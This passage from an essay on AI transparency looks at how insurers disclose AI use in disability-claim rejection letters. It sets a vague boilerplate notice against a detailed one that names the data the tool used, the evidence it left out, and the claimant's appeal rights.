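People soon stop noticing a notice that never changes. Prajod and colleagues told their participants to read the notice before the article, but six of the original 40 had missed or skipped it in at least one session. Some participants compared long notices to the cookie warnings they accept without reading. If the insurer uses its tool on every claim, "we use AI" will be true of every letter and won't help any claimant decide whether to appeal. Fifteen participants suggested a short notice with more detail for those who want it. This would suit a rejection letter quite well, as long as the short part gives the reason for the rejection.

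Disclosure can also shift the blame. A warning that AI can make mistakes is sensible on an insurance assessor's screen, because the assessor can check the output. In a letter to the claimant, the same warning leaves her to catch errors, though she has seen neither the tool nor the file, and the insurer may later use it as proof that it warned her. A lawyer shifts blame in a similar way by treating a client's consent to a tool receiving her data as consent to accept bad advice. Phrases such as "the system rejected your claim" are worse still, because they present the person responsible for the decision as someone merely reporting it.

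Some explanations reveal too much about other people. The list of scores that the Austrian expert wanted would have helped CK verify her own score, but it could also have exposed other people's scores. An insurer faces the same problem if it explains a rejection by telling the claimant that it paid a colleague at the same warehouse because the colleague's back injury was more severe. The claimant could probably identify the colleague. The GDPR ruling offers a reasonable solution, which is to let an authority or a court see the comparison and tell the claimant only as much as she needs.

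The claimant's own data also needs some protection, because a relative may open the letter, or the claimant may have to show it to her employer or landlord. The letter can say "your diagnosis" without naming the illness.

### Two notices for the disability claim

The insurer's lawyers might be happy with this notice at the foot of the rejection letter:

> We use advanced technologies, which may include AI, to serve you better. Our decisions have appropriate human oversight. AI can make mistakes. You can contact us with any questions.

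The insurer's notice contains none of the four statements, although it looks like disclosure. By writing "may include", the insurer avoids confirming that it used AI on this claim. The notice gives no information about the claimant's data or the reason for the rejection, and "appropriate human oversight" could mean anything from an hour of reading to a single click.

The second notice covers the same rejection, on the assumption that the assessor confirmed it without opening the doctor's letter. All the details are invented.

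| Line of the notice | What the claimant can check or contest |
|---|---|
| Your policy pays if illness prevents you from doing your own job. We enclose the full definition. | She can compare the rule with her own copy of the policy. |
| We rejected your claim because we think you could do desk-based work. | She can object that desk work is irrelevant under that rule. |
| An AI tool recommended rejection before our assessor decided. | She can ask for a fresh decision by someone who hasn't seen the recommendation. |
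| The tool received your age, occupation, earnings, policy start date, waiting period, last day worked, earlier claims, diagnosis, medication and union membership. | She can ask to see the entries, correct any that are wrong and ask why the tool needed the last one. |
| The tool did not receive your doctor's letter. | She can point out that the recommendation ignored her main evidence. |
| Our software supplier and the company that hosts its AI model processed these data. They delete them after 90 days. | She can ask who the companies are and whether they have deleted her data. |
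| Assessor 417 made this decision after reading the claim record, but not the doctor's letter. | She can complain that nobody considered the letter, and the insurer can identify who was responsible. |
| Evidence of the tasks you can no longer do in your job could change the decision. | She can ask her doctor or employer for exactly that. |
| You can appeal within 60 days. A different assessor will read the whole file before seeing any AI recommendation. | She has a deadline and a promise to which she can hold the insurer. |

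The first two lines are the most valuable, and neither is about AI. Anyone who reads them together can see the mistake, including the assessor who has to approve the insurer's letter. Few assessors would sign a line admitting that they hadn't read the doctor's letter. They would be more likely to read it, so the notice might do most of its good before the insurer sends it. None of the experiments tested a notice like this, and an insurer could defeat it by having software fill in "after reading the whole file" every time.

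Most of the content isn't new. US federal rules for employer-sponsored disability plans already require a denial to give specific reasons, refer to the plan terms they are based on, and describe any further information the claimant needs to supply. The lines about the tool go beyond what those rules were written to cover.

The line about the ten fields comes too late for the claimant to refuse. The insurer should have told her on the claim form which data it would send to outside companies, and it should not have sent her union membership. She can't tell from the letter whether her membership counted against her, and the assessor doesn't know either. But she now knows the tool had it, so she can ask the insurer to test whether it made a difference. If the insurer refuses, she can take the question to the data protection authority, which can demand the information.
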